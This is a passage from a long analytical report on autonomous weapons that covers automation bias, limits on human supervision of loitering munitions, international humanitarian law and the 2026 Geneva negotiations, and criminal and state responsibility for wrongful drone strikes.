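Good software can make both kinds of lapse more likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If the munition's software is wrong once in 1,000 alerts and the soldier handles ten alerts a day, he will meet a mistake about once every 100 days, after many weeks in which checking the picture never changed anything.

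People can also defer to a machine without noticing. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants who received ethical advice from a robot often wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none mentioned following it blindly. But the title of another paper, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, describes a subtler influence. Suppose the soldier thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the truck is carrying a mortar, and the software's score is 0.9. If he treats the score as a probability and averages the two, he gets 60 per cent and lets the attack go ahead, even though the picture had persuaded him that the load was probably pipe.

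### How many drones can one person supervise?

So far the soldier has had only one munition to watch. Armies would like each person to oversee many, and Hepworth and colleagues expect the human role to move from controlling individual robots towards commanding them. Robotics researchers estimate the limit with a formula for fan-out, the number of robots that one person can handle:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

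Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it each time it needs attention. While one robot works alone, the person can attend to others. The number of robots she can supervise is therefore neglect time divided by interaction time, plus 1 for the robot she has just left.

If each loitering munition raises an alert every ten minutes on average, and the supervisor needs 15 seconds to study the picture and decide, the formula gives 600 ÷ 15 + 1, or 41 munitions.

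If the picture takes five seconds to arrive, and she needs another ten to work out where this munition is and what she knows about the place, each alert takes 30 seconds and the limit falls to 600 ÷ 30 + 1, or 21. The ten seconds allowed for a veto in the imagined attack would be too short for even one such review.

Overlapping alerts reduce the number of munitions she can supervise much further, because the formula assumes that alerts come one at a time. The other 20 munitions together raise two alerts a minute. If these come at random, the formula used earlier for civilians walking into a danger area gives a 63 per cent chance that, when an alert arrives, she is still dealing with another from the previous 30 seconds. To keep that chance below 10 per cent, she could supervise only three munitions.

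Even three may be too many, because real alerts tend to come in groups. If a line of tractors comes over a hill and the software misclassifies them as military vehicles, every munition with the tractors in view may raise an alert at once. The supervisor would then have the least time to check each picture when the software is repeating the same error.

### What a reviewer can remove

In the imagined town, the detector flagged 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. How much a reviewer helps depends on how independently of the detector she judges these vehicles. The figures below are invented and apply only if she approves all 19 military vehicles.

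| Reviewer | Civilian vehicles rejected | Civilian vehicles still attacked | Share of attacks on military vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 20 | 49% |
| Mostly defers, rejects 30% of false positives | 6 | 14 | 58% |
| Judges independently, rejects 90% of false positives | 18 | 2 | 90% |

In both of the last two cases, an army could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every target. The cadets' results suggest that a suspicious reviewer would also reject some real targets, so the extra safety would make the army less effective militarily.

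Rejecting 90 per cent of the civilian vehicles is hard if the reviewer sees only the image the software analysed. Suppose that 12 of the 20 civilian vehicles are lorries with cranes that neither people nor software can distinguish from rocket launchers in the image. A reviewer who rejected 90 per cent of the other eight, but none of the lorries, would let about 13 civilian vehicles through, almost as many as the reviewer who mostly defers.

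A separate source of information could help identify those lorries. A second drone might see them from the side, or troops nearby might know that a building firm uses them. The extra source has to be independent, because more people watching the same video may all make the same mistake, as the team in Kabul did. The Patriot crew's missing link to headquarters mattered because headquarters could have told them something that was not in their radar data.

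Displays can help by showing what the machine has not been able to identify. For the pickup, "long object, load unclear" would be more useful than a score of 0.9. After the Tornado's loss, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and a similar warning could have helped the sailors on the Gettysburg. Some evidence suggests that trained people respond to such information. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they believed that the adviser had been extensively tested, but in 4.6 per cent when they believed that testing was still under way. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. For controls, CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends consistent designs, especially for systems likely to be upgraded. An order to make launchers "ready", for example, should not mean "prepare" in one mode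 and "fire" in another.

Training has to include cases in which the machine is wrong. After 2003 the US Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its Patriot courses and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley welcomed this but wrote in 2017 that the courses were still too short and that crews still made similar errors in tests when events departed from the script. Holbrook and colleagues suggest having people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only on request. But most of their own participants changed their answers after the robot spoke, even though they had already committed to them, so answering first does not offer much protection by itself.

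Slowing the attack down gives the supervisor time to use these other aids. This is often impossible in missile defence, and Hawley himself supports a high level of automation against many ballistic missiles at once, because human operators could not keep up. A pickup on a country road is rarely so urgent. If the munition has fuel for another half hour, it can follow the truck while the soldier calls somebody who knows the farm. Its designers could also make the munition break off, rather than attack, unless he presses "approve". He would then be choosing each target himself, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous under the US directive, and an enemy could stop the attack by jamming the link, whatever the truck was carrying.

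## Does the law require a person to identify each target?

If a munition attacks only when the soldier presses "approve", he has to identify the truck himself. Additional Protocol I does not explicitly require a person to do this for every target. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which implies that people decide. It does not specify whether they must decide about one particular truck, as the drone's pilot did, or may decide about a type of truck, as the soldier without a radio link did. Armies may use autonomous weapons wherever they have good enough grounds for a decision about a type of target, provided that such a decision can satisfy the duty of distinction. Otherwise, even the Phalanx guns that have protected warships for more than forty years are hard to justify legally.

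### Judgement before the launch and after it

Elliot Winter, a legal scholar, argued in a 2020 article that distinction requires judgement that machines lack. Critics who take this view usually point out that a person's status can depend on intentions and circumstances, and that software cannot assess either by comparing sensor readings with a profile. They conclude that when the software makes the final selection, nobody has distinguished the civilian from the fighter.

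Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at Hamburg University of Technology, replies to the critics in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the duty to distinguish falls on the person who uses a weapon. The law doesn't require a rifle or a shell to distinguish anything, and neither can. The user can meet much of this duty before the launch by choosing where, when and against what to use the weapon. Wood thinks the user should consider what the weapon does reliably, what it does badly, and whether its likely errors would hit civilians in that particular place. Citing Winter's article, he also says machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, so he and Winter disagree mainly about whether recognition is enough.

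Winter's objection is strong when an important judgement remains to be made after the launch. A commander who sends anti-tank munitions against an armoured column in empty desert has made nearly all the judgements beforehand. On the country road, nobody can know before the launch what a particular pickup will be carrying, and no person checks afterwards.

Judging in advance also requires a weapon that behaves as its user expects. The ICRC argues that a weapon is already unlawful if its user cannot understand or predict what it will do, because using it amounts to firing blind. It thinks weapons whose software keeps learning after activation would probably be unlawful for this reason. Wood grants that probabilistic software makes a weapon harder to predict, but would ask only whether the weapon is predictable enough for the mission.

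### A bomb or a drone for the command centre?

A harder case is a launch in which the attacker expects the software to select some civilians. Wood gives the example of an enemy command centre in a city. Most people inside are soldiers, but five to ten are civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. A few dozen more people work in the office building next door. Wood supposes that the centre's military value is high enough to make up to twenty civilian deaths proportionate.

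The attacker has a guided bomb and a small armed drone. The drone recognises combat dress very reliably but weapons in people's hands less reliably, so it would shoot some of the cleaners and secretaries.

| | Guided bomb | Armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers inside | All killed | All killed |
| Civilians inside (five to ten) | All killed | Three to five killed |
| Workers next door | Small risk | No risk if the drone stays in its area |

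Both attacks pass Wood's proportionality test. But Article 57 also requires the attacker to choose means that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and the drone would kill about half as many civilians as the bomb. Wood concludes that using the bomb would be unlawful and that the army would have to use the autonomous drone, unless it had an overriding need to keep the drone for another mission.

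The duty to minimise harm may require even more than Wood argues. In his example, the drone finds every soldier by his uniform, so recognising weapons does not help it find soldiers and only leads it to kill the cleaners. If the attacker can switch off weapon recognition, Article 57 would oblige him to do so, because the drone would kill just as many soldiers and few or no civilians. He would not have this option against fighters who wear no uniform.

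A drone that goes from room to room gives the soldiers in the building time to surrender, which a bomb does not, and some may do so. Wood expects the drone to kill every soldier inside. Article 40 of the Protocol forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, and Wood accepts in a footnote that a weapon guaranteed to kill all enemy combatants would be impermissible. The drone would therefore have to recognise surrender, or the attacker would have to restrict it in some other way, but Wood mentions neither in his example.

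Wood also assumes that the attacker knows roughly how many civilians the drone will shoot. A real commander would need test results from similar buildings to estimate this.

### Is a civilian wronged differently if the weapon selects her?

The bomb kills a secretary because she works in the building, whereas the drone kills her because its software misidentifies her telephone as a pistol and selects her as an enemy. The principle of distinction forbids making civilians the object of attack, and the drone seems to do that, even though it kills fewer people than the bomb.

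Wood answers by asking who would have broken the rule, and when. At launch, the attacker directs the drone at the command centre, a military objective, as he would the bomb. He doesn't want to kill the secretary with either weapon. If the fault were using a weapon that can't reliably distinguish her from a soldier, using the bomb would be worse, because it can't distinguish between people at all.

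Wood also finds no breach when the drone fires, because no person is acting then. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Wood argues that only people can perform acts, and that a machine carries out a process a person has started. He concludes that in both cases the secretary's death is incidental harm, which the law permits if the attacker has minimised it and it is not excessive.

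According to Wood, some scholars and the International Criminal Court would say that the bomb also breaks the rule of distinction, because the attacker cannot destroy the centre without killing the civilians inside. Wood thinks this view would reward an enemy who takes hostages or puts his headquarters among civilians.

To test the objection, suppose that the bomb and the drone would each kill four civilians. On Wood's account, distinction then gives no reason to prefer either weapon. Many people would still feel that the drone does the secretary an additional wrong. Comparing the drone strike with a raid by soldiers helps to explain what that wrong might be.

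A commander who sends soldiers to clear the building may know from experience that they will shoot a few civilians by mistake, but few people would say that ordering the raid is an attack on civilians. Each soldier who meets the secretary must still look at what she is holding and treat her as a civilian if he is in doubt. Once the drone is inside, nobody has that duty towards her, since Wood himself insists that machines have no duties. Whoever set the score at which the drone fires decided in advance, without seeing her, how much doubt would protect her.

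She has no such protection against the bomb, which would kill her whatever anyone believed about her. The drone is therefore better than the bomb but worse than the raid, and the attacker's legal position depends partly on whether a raid was feasible. The objection shows that selection by software can harm a civilian in a way other than raising her risk of death, but it doesn't show that the attacker should have dropped the bomb.

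### One attack or forty-four?

Much of Wood's reply depends on treating the drone's whole mission as a single attack on a building. The ICRC instead considers it a separate attack each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a specific person or object, even though all of these attacks begin at activation.

If, hypothetically, the drone shoots forty soldiers and four civilians in the building, Wood counts one attack on a military objective with four incidental deaths. On that reading, the law requires the commander to use the drone. The ICRC would count forty-four attacks, four of them on civilians. It wants the commander to be sure beforehand that every strike will be lawful, so on its reading a commander who expects four unlawful strikes is forbidden to launch.

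The Protocol does not say how to count attacks, and the ICRC acknowledges that views differ. The ICRC supports its own reading with the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply as soon as someone lays the mine, before anyone steps on it. However, no army can literally guarantee that every strike will be lawful, even strikes by its own infantry.

Wood's reading is harder to defend when no building surrounds the target. If the munition over the road hits the farmer's truck, and the truck was the only thing there, the farmer wasn't near a military objective. To call his death incidental, a lawyer would have to say that the soldier directed the attack at the road, or at a mortar team somewhere along it. A piece of land can be a military objective because of its location, but an ordinary farm road seldom is. Article 51 also forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military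 objectives in a town or village as one target. If an army could define its target as "any mortar truck in the valley", it could call every farmer it killed there by mistake collateral damage.

Wood extends his argument beyond buildings. He would let a commander risk such mistakes with anti-tank weapons if destroying the enemy's armour is important enough and no more discriminating weapon is available. He also says the stakes could have justified less precise weapons at Remagen in 1945, where the Allies badly needed to capture the bridge intact to cross the Rhine. He relies on proportionality to limit the mistakes in such cases. The protection of wrongly selected civilians then depends on how much the commander wants the target, which is the kind of weighing that distinction is supposed to exclude.

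### Two rules that the ICRC wants to add

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes wording for two rules that would avoid much of this dispute by restricting what autonomous weapons may attack. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would limit the remaining weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships.

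The ICRC's case for banning autonomous weapons that target people rests partly on how quickly a person's status can change. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warns that armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify the weapons, and that police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

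Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature addresses changes of use, such as a requisitioned bus that returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. Under these rules, nobody would have to identify each tank, because recognising an object as a tank is almost enough to establish that it is a military target. The rules would prohibit autonomous munitions from hunting pickups. They would also prohibit Wood's drone, and if the attacker then dropped the bomb, five to ten civilians would die instead of three to five.

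The ICRC's best answer is that a treaty has to be judged on all the ways armies will use a weapon, including the careless ones. It points to anti-personnel mines, which states tried to restrict before many agreed to a complete ban. Wood's example shows that a ban could lead to more deaths in some attacks, but not whether it would do so overall. That depends on how often armies would use the drones instead of a bomb, and how often they would use them where they would otherwise not have attacked.

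The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate in Geneva, records the ICRC's delegate saying during the last week of talks that the law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack. Even the ICRC does not claim that existing law requires a person to control the weapon directly. A person can control effects by choosing each target, but also by keeping the weapon away from everything it might wrongly select.

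### Does distance lower the duty?

Courts judge attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so an attacker who sees less may seem to have a lighter duty. Wood gives the example of a fast jet pilot who strafes the same position several times and has virtually no way of telling whether the first pass left wounded soldiers who are now out of the fight. The First Geneva Convention also obliges armies to search for the wounded without delay, but according to the ICRC commentary Wood quotes, this duty depends on what a reasonable commander would do in the circumstances.

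Wood applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. How well a weapon can recognise a wounded man depends on its sensors and its distance from him, and this affects where and how a commander may use it. Distance alone doesn't change the duty, since the drone pilot on another continent can see the people in the pickup when the soldier in the valley can't.

Wood writes in a footnote that a system's limitations are neither a justification nor an excuse. If they were, an army could reduce its duties by fitting worse cameras. Instead, the limitations restrict where a commander may use the system.

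The duty to take feasible precautions also covers the choice of weapon. A commander who chooses a weapon that will provide little information after launch has to justify that choice, and needs better information before launch to compensate.

A poor army may lawfully make some attacks that would be unlawful for a richer one, because the law requires only feasible precautions. Suppose a commander sends an unlinked munition along a road. If he has an idle video drone that could do the job, he has probably failed to take a feasible precaution. If his drone is watching over an ambulance convoy, that may be a good enough reason not to use it for the attack. If his army owns no video drones, he must still use whatever scouts, reports and maps he has, but the law does not demand equipment he lacks.

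This leaves a gap when governments buy their weapons. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to check whether the law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances, but not whether a different weapon would let the operator see more. A government that buys only munitions without a video link reduces what will be feasible for its commanders in attacks years later, and no article clearly forbids this.

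### What governments agreed in September 2026

The expert group in Geneva adopted a "set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. The elements are not a treaty, and the group expressly left open whether they would become one.

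The definition covers a weapon that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, in a way that results in loss of life. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by Aurel Sari, explains the importance of the word "capable". In another United Nations transcript, the group's chair stated that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a drone that can choose its own targets meets the definition even when a pilot chooses them.

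The chair also distinguished, much as the US directive does, between a specific group of targets that planners have picked out themselves and a category of targets. The munition that searches for pickups is therefore autonomous under both texts.

Sari sees a difficulty in applying the definition to networked weapons, because it covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", which need not be parts of one machine. One drone might spot a truck, a computer elsewhere might classify it, and a second drone might attack it, with the roles changing from one strike to the next. Sari warns that a sensor may count as part of the weapon merely because it could feed data to such a network, and that states might then have to review it as a weapon. Finding out whether a person identified the target may also require examining a different part of the network for each strike.

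Meeting the definition does not make a weapon unlawful. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 did not require a person to approve each target. Its requirements for human involvement were mainly in paragraph 36, which delegates negotiated almost word by word. The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with the law. The necessary human role varies with the situation, so a gun defending a ship from missiles may need less human involvement than a drone over a town. The draft's measures included a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, and a bar on weapons significantly changing their own mission parameters without human intervention.

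In the final week the wording became "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate said the older phrase could suggest continuous human control over a weapon while it operates. People might instead exercise judgement through the weapon's design, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. Britain also supported the change, arguing that human control is only one kind of control an army needs. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new.

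Delegates also discussed wording that would have people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this implied constant control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. This is a good argument for defence against missiles, but a much weaker one for a munition that searches a road for forty minutes. Bangladesh had the opposite worry, that "indirect" control would let human involvement become remote or merely procedural.

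Before the adoption, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also denied that its acceptance of the text was evidence of settled customary law. The denial matters because lawyers can use texts that states adopt by consensus to argue about what custom requires. Turkey's statement does not bind other governments, but several had taken similar positions during the debate. Canada said that control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack.

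The ICRC had hoped for more than the final text provides. Earlier drafts had restricted autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, but that restriction was gone by August. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting for the November conference, held a week after the text was adopted. The chair's summary of the text at that meeting mentioned neither the restriction nor a ban on targeting people. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

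### The review conference of November 2026

Governments at the preparatory meeting also remained far apart on the next step. Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate, and Austria said that more discussion without one would solve nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of human control. The United States praised the agreed text and proposed several more years of expert work, with voluntary exchanges about how states apply existing law. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

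In October, Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reported a compromise from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador in charge of this part of the conference. Governments would negotiate for fifteen days in each of the next two years and complete a "draft protocol", a binding addition to the existing convention, by 2028. Seven countries had proposed producing a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

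Such majorities do not decide the matter in Geneva, where the convention's members act by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The conference ended on 20 November without a mandate to negotiate a protocol. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the experts will continue drafting an instrument until 2028 and will recommend whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia.

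American policy does not require a person to identify each target either. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement. It also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, and to break off or get input from an operator if it can't. Approved weapons may select targets within those limits.

Public statements by the American and Chinese governments in November sounded stricter, but did not specify at what point a human must be involved. After presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Both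 statements could cover the soldier who sets a profile and launches as well as the pilot who picks out the truck.

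## Who is responsible when the wrong person or object is hit?

Suppose the munition without a radio link hit the pickup, which was carrying irrigation pipe, and killed the farmer. His family may demand compensation from the state whose army launched the weapon. A prosecutor may investigate whether anyone committed a war crime. The army may discipline its members for poor work, whether or not it was criminal. Because these procedures have different tests, a state can owe compensation for a death even if no court could convict anyone of it, and an officer can lose his career over an attack that his government considers lawful.

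### The state that launched the weapon

A state is responsible under international law if it breaches one of its obligations through conduct that counts as its own. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Whatever soldiers do in their official role counts as the state's conduct, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands".

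The state is also responsible when the weapon is autonomous, because the soldier who launched it and the officers who approved the mission are members of its armed forces. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Geneva expert group's 2022 report affirmed that wrongful acts involving these weapons entail the responsibility of the state. A government therefore can't escape responsibility for hitting the farmer on the grounds that software selected him.

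The state might still reply that its soldiers made an honest mistake. The 2001 articles contain no general requirement of fault, so whether that defence works depends on the rule in question. The duty to take feasible precautions concerns what the soldiers did, so their sincere belief about the truck does not excuse the state if they had a camera drone free and left it on the ground.

Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake can breach the rule of distinction. On a strict view, an attack on a civilian breaches the rule whatever the attacker believed. On a more lenient view, an attacker who reasonably mistook a farmer for someone carrying a mortar did not direct the attack at a civilian, so the state owes the farmer's family nothing. The Rendulic rule supports the lenient view, but it comes from a criminal trial. The reasons for not imprisoning a soldier over a reasonable mistake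 are much weaker when the question is whether a government should pay compensation.

States often avoid the question by paying without admitting liability. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, and in 1996 the two governments settled for $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million was for the victims' families. The Los Angeles Times reported that the United States made condolence payments to the families of those killed and wounded in Uruzgan.

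Such payments depend on the attacker's goodwill, because families can seldom force a state to pay. Only states can sue at the International Court of Justice, and one country's courts usually refuse to judge another country's military operations. Suing in the attacker's own courts may also fail. In 2016 Germany's highest civil court rejected claims by relatives of people killed in the Kunduz tanker strike, ruling that German state liability law did not cover the army's combat operations abroad.

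### When is a mistake a crime?

Article 8(2)(b)(i) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC), defines the main crime as intentionally directing attacks against the civilian population or against individual civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities. The next clause covers intentional attacks on civilian objects, such as the truck. Both clauses apply to wars between states. For civil wars, the statute repeats the first clause but has no general equivalent of the second. Under the court's list of elements, a person can commit these crimes even if the weapon misses, because the crime is directing the attack.

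Article 30 sets the required state of mind. The accused must mean to act as he did, and must either mean to cause the result or be aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". He must also know the relevant circumstances, in this case that the man in the truck is a civilian. ICC judges have generally read the article to mean that recklessness, seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway, is not enough for guilt.

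Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if the accused therefore lacked this state of mind. The mistake only has to be genuine, though judges are unlikely to believe an absurd one. A mistake about whether the conduct is a crime is generally no defence. An operator who knows he is watching a farmer, but thinks farmers in a red zone are lawful targets, is mistaken about the law, not the facts.

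German prosecutors applied similar reasoning to the Kunduz strike under their national law. In 2010 they closed their case against the colonel who had ordered it because they accepted that he had believed only insurgents were at the tankers.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a broader test. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994, when its snipers and gunners attacked civilians in the besieged city. In 2003, his trial judges took the word "wilfully" from Additional Protocol I and held that it covers recklessness but not negligence. The prosecution also had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. The appeals judges kept this test in 2006 and increased his sentence from 20 years to life.

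| What the attacker thought about the farmer | Crime under the Rome Statute? | Crime under the *Galić* test? | Grounds for discipline? | Is the state responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that he was a civilian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Saw a serious risk that he was, and attacked anyway | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carelessly skipped a feasible check | No | No | Yes | Yes, for the missing precaution |
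| Made every feasible check and was still wrong | No | No | Not usually | Disputed |

The soldier who launched without a link was not thinking of this particular farmer, so a court would have to consider what he knew about the weapon. Suppose he sends 20 of these munitions into the imagined town, knowing that only 49 per cent of the vehicles they flag there are military. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 strikes hit military vehicles is 0.49 to the power of 20, which is less than one in a million. He is practically certain to hit civilian vehicles, which looks very much like awareness that something will occur in the ordinary course of events.

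With a single launch, however, he takes a 51 per cent risk, which is recklessness. The *Galić* test covers recklessness, but Article 30 probably doesn't. No international court appears to have decided whether to judge such a soldier by the single launch or the whole series. He could also argue, as Wood would, that he directed every munition at military vehicles and that the civilian losses were incidental.

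Article 28 can make commanders guilty of crimes they did not order. It applies if forces under a commander's effective control commit crimes because he failed to control them properly. He must also have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish crimes that he knew or should have known about. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than Article 30's. But Article 28 applies only if a subordinate commits a crime, which a munition can't do.

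In *Current U.S. Air Force Drone Operations*, Drake (2011) treats command responsibility as the main way to hold commanders to account for drone attacks. Drake, an Air National Guard captain, also describes how accountability moved between people on small research flights. As the pilot beside the runway, he would announce "Passing off RPA 1", and the operator in the control station became accountable for the next part of the mission after verifying that he had control. A soldier who launches an unsupervised munition cannot hand over accountability in this way because no one takes control after him.

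### Letters of reprimand for Uruzgan, no punishment for Kabul

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, punished six officers by letter over the Uruzgan attack. U.S. Forces Afghanistan announced reprimands for four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and milder admonishments for two junior officers. Some accounts mention only the four reprimands. The Los Angeles Times, which counted all six punishments, reported that a reprimand usually ends an officer's career, whereas the admonishments stayed in the junior officers' local files.

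The air force was responsible for reviewing the Predator crew's conduct, and McChrystal asked it to investigate. His own investigators had found fault with far more than the decision to fire. For example, two command posts waited 12 hours to report likely civilian casualties, which they should have reported immediately. Nobody appears to have faced a criminal trial.

The U.S. Air Force inquiry into the Kabul strike found no violation of law, including the law of war, because the people involved had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat. Its classified report went to the chain of command to consider accountability. In December 2021 the Defense Department announced that it would not punish anyone.

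A genuine belief that the target was military is a good defense against the charge of intentionally attacking civilians, but it doesn't show that the team took all feasible precautions, such as finding out whose office the driver had visited. The public summary includes the finding of no violation but not the reasoning on this point, so outsiders can't check it.

Under the *Galić* test, prosecutors would probably not have won convictions for the Kabul strike either, unless they could show that somebody had recognised a serious risk that the driver was a civilian. The Uruzgan strike is less clear, because the Predator's pilot had heard reports of children and passed them on in weaker terms. A prosecutor could at least have asked whether he had seen the risk and disregarded it. But he neither fired nor gave the order, and the captain who gave it had not heard the original reports.

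National military law covers less serious failures. American military law, for instance, makes dereliction of duty an offence, and negligence can be enough to prove it. The lack of trials therefore partly reflects decisions by commanders and prosecutors. A new international crime of recklessness would still depend on someone's willingness to bring charges.

### Prosecuting the pilots in Kherson

A recording of the drone's video lets prosecutors see what the operator saw. If it shows a person with a plastic bag running away and the drone following them before dropping its explosive, the operator can hardly claim that he knew nothing about his target. He might still say that he took the person for a soldier, which would be a defence under Article 32 if it were true. The captions weaken that defence, because someone who thinks that "any movement is a target" is ignoring the difference between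 civilians and soldiers, not mistaking one for the other.

The recording doesn't show who held the controls, so prosecutors have to identify the operator through other evidence, perhaps phone data, unit records or statements from captured soldiers. They also have to establish that the recording is authentic. The UN Commission linked Telegram channels to specific units, which is a useful start but doesn't prove that a particular pilot was responsible.

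Article 28 applies well to the pilots' commanders because the pilots are human subordinates who can commit crimes, and the videos were public for months. A commander whose unit's recordings appeared on a popular channel would struggle to argue that he had no reason to know of the crimes. A commander who ordered the attacks is liable for the order itself, so the prosecution would not need Article 28.

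Ukraine has started to prosecute individuals. УНН's *В суд направили дело против 10 военнослужащих рф за атаки с дронов* (2026) reported in September that a case against ten Russian servicemen had gone to court. They are charged with violating the laws and customs of war by attacking civilians, medical staff and rescuers with drones in Kherson region in 2025. A referral to court is not a conviction, and any defendants in Russia are unlikely to appear.

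Ukrainian forces killed another suspect, a Russian operator whom Позняковская (2026), in *Охота на мирных жителей*, linked to attacks on civilians in Kherson and to a group that published videos of the attacks. He was a lawful target as a member of the enemy's armed forces, whatever he had done, but he now cannot stand trial, where he might have been able to testify about his orders.

Russia has prosecuted Ukrainian operators too. The state broadcaster RT reported in June that a court had sentenced one in his absence to life in prison for killing a civilian in Bryansk region, which borders Ukraine (*Оператор дрона ВСУ приговорён к пожизненному заключению*, 2026). The report relies on Russia's Investigative Committee, and because the defendant was absent, nobody could question him about what he had seen or believed.

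The ICC could try these crimes, since it has jurisdiction over war crimes committed on Ukrainian territory even though Russia is not a member. It has issued warrants for senior Russian officers over missile attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have announced a warrant for a drone operator in Kherson.

### Four possible suspects in Zaporizhzhia

The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was heading for a petrol station when it hit an apartment building. If the investigators are right that it had no pilot, a court cannot reconstruct what a pilot saw of the victims. But several people made decisions before the launch, and Ukrainian officials say the station was civilian. If so, the relevant crime is directing an attack at a civilian object, and the fact that the drone crashed before reaching the station does not excuse the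 attack.

The person who launched the drone is guilty if he knew that its target was an ordinary petrol station and meant to attack it. But if an officer handed him a loaded drone and told him that it would hit an army fuel depot, his mistake would be a defence under Article 32. He would then be in a similar position to an artilleryman who fires at coordinates from headquarters.

The launcher's ignorance does not excuse the commander. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even an innocent one. A commander who had received reports of the drones' earlier attacks on the city could not easily claim that he did not know what they were for. If he said he believed that the stations supplied the army, prosecutors would have to show that this was false and that he did not really believe it.

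Whoever chose propane tanks as the target type may be the most important suspect. Propane tanks are not military by nature, so choosing them calls for an explanation that choosing battle tanks would not. The stored image classes and the coordinates of a civilian station would together be good evidence of what that person wanted the drone to attack. However, if one officer chose the class and another chose the station, each could say he had expected the other to check whether the target was military. Prosecutors would have to show what each knew about the complete plan.

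The developer usually has a weaker connection to the crime. Under Article 25, a person who helps someone commit a crime is liable only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it, while a person who contributes to a group's crime can be liable if they know what the group intends. An engineer who trained the software to recognise propane tanks for attacks on civilian petrol stations could be liable, but one who wrote a general tracking program probably would not be. Nvidia, whose small computer reached the drone through resellers, has an even weaker connection, because selling a widely available part shows neither purpose nor knowledge.

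If the station was a lawful target, the case becomes much harder, because the prosecution would have to prove that somebody launched the attack knowing it would cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. Using a drone that could not fly round a building may have been reckless over a city, but the Rome Statute has no general crime of using an unreliable weapon.

### Does autonomy create a responsibility gap?

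In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons leave a gap in responsibility. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he argues that this can't be the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine. The programmer can't foresee everything that a learning machine will do and may have warned the army about its limits. The officer doesn't control which target the machine chooses. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

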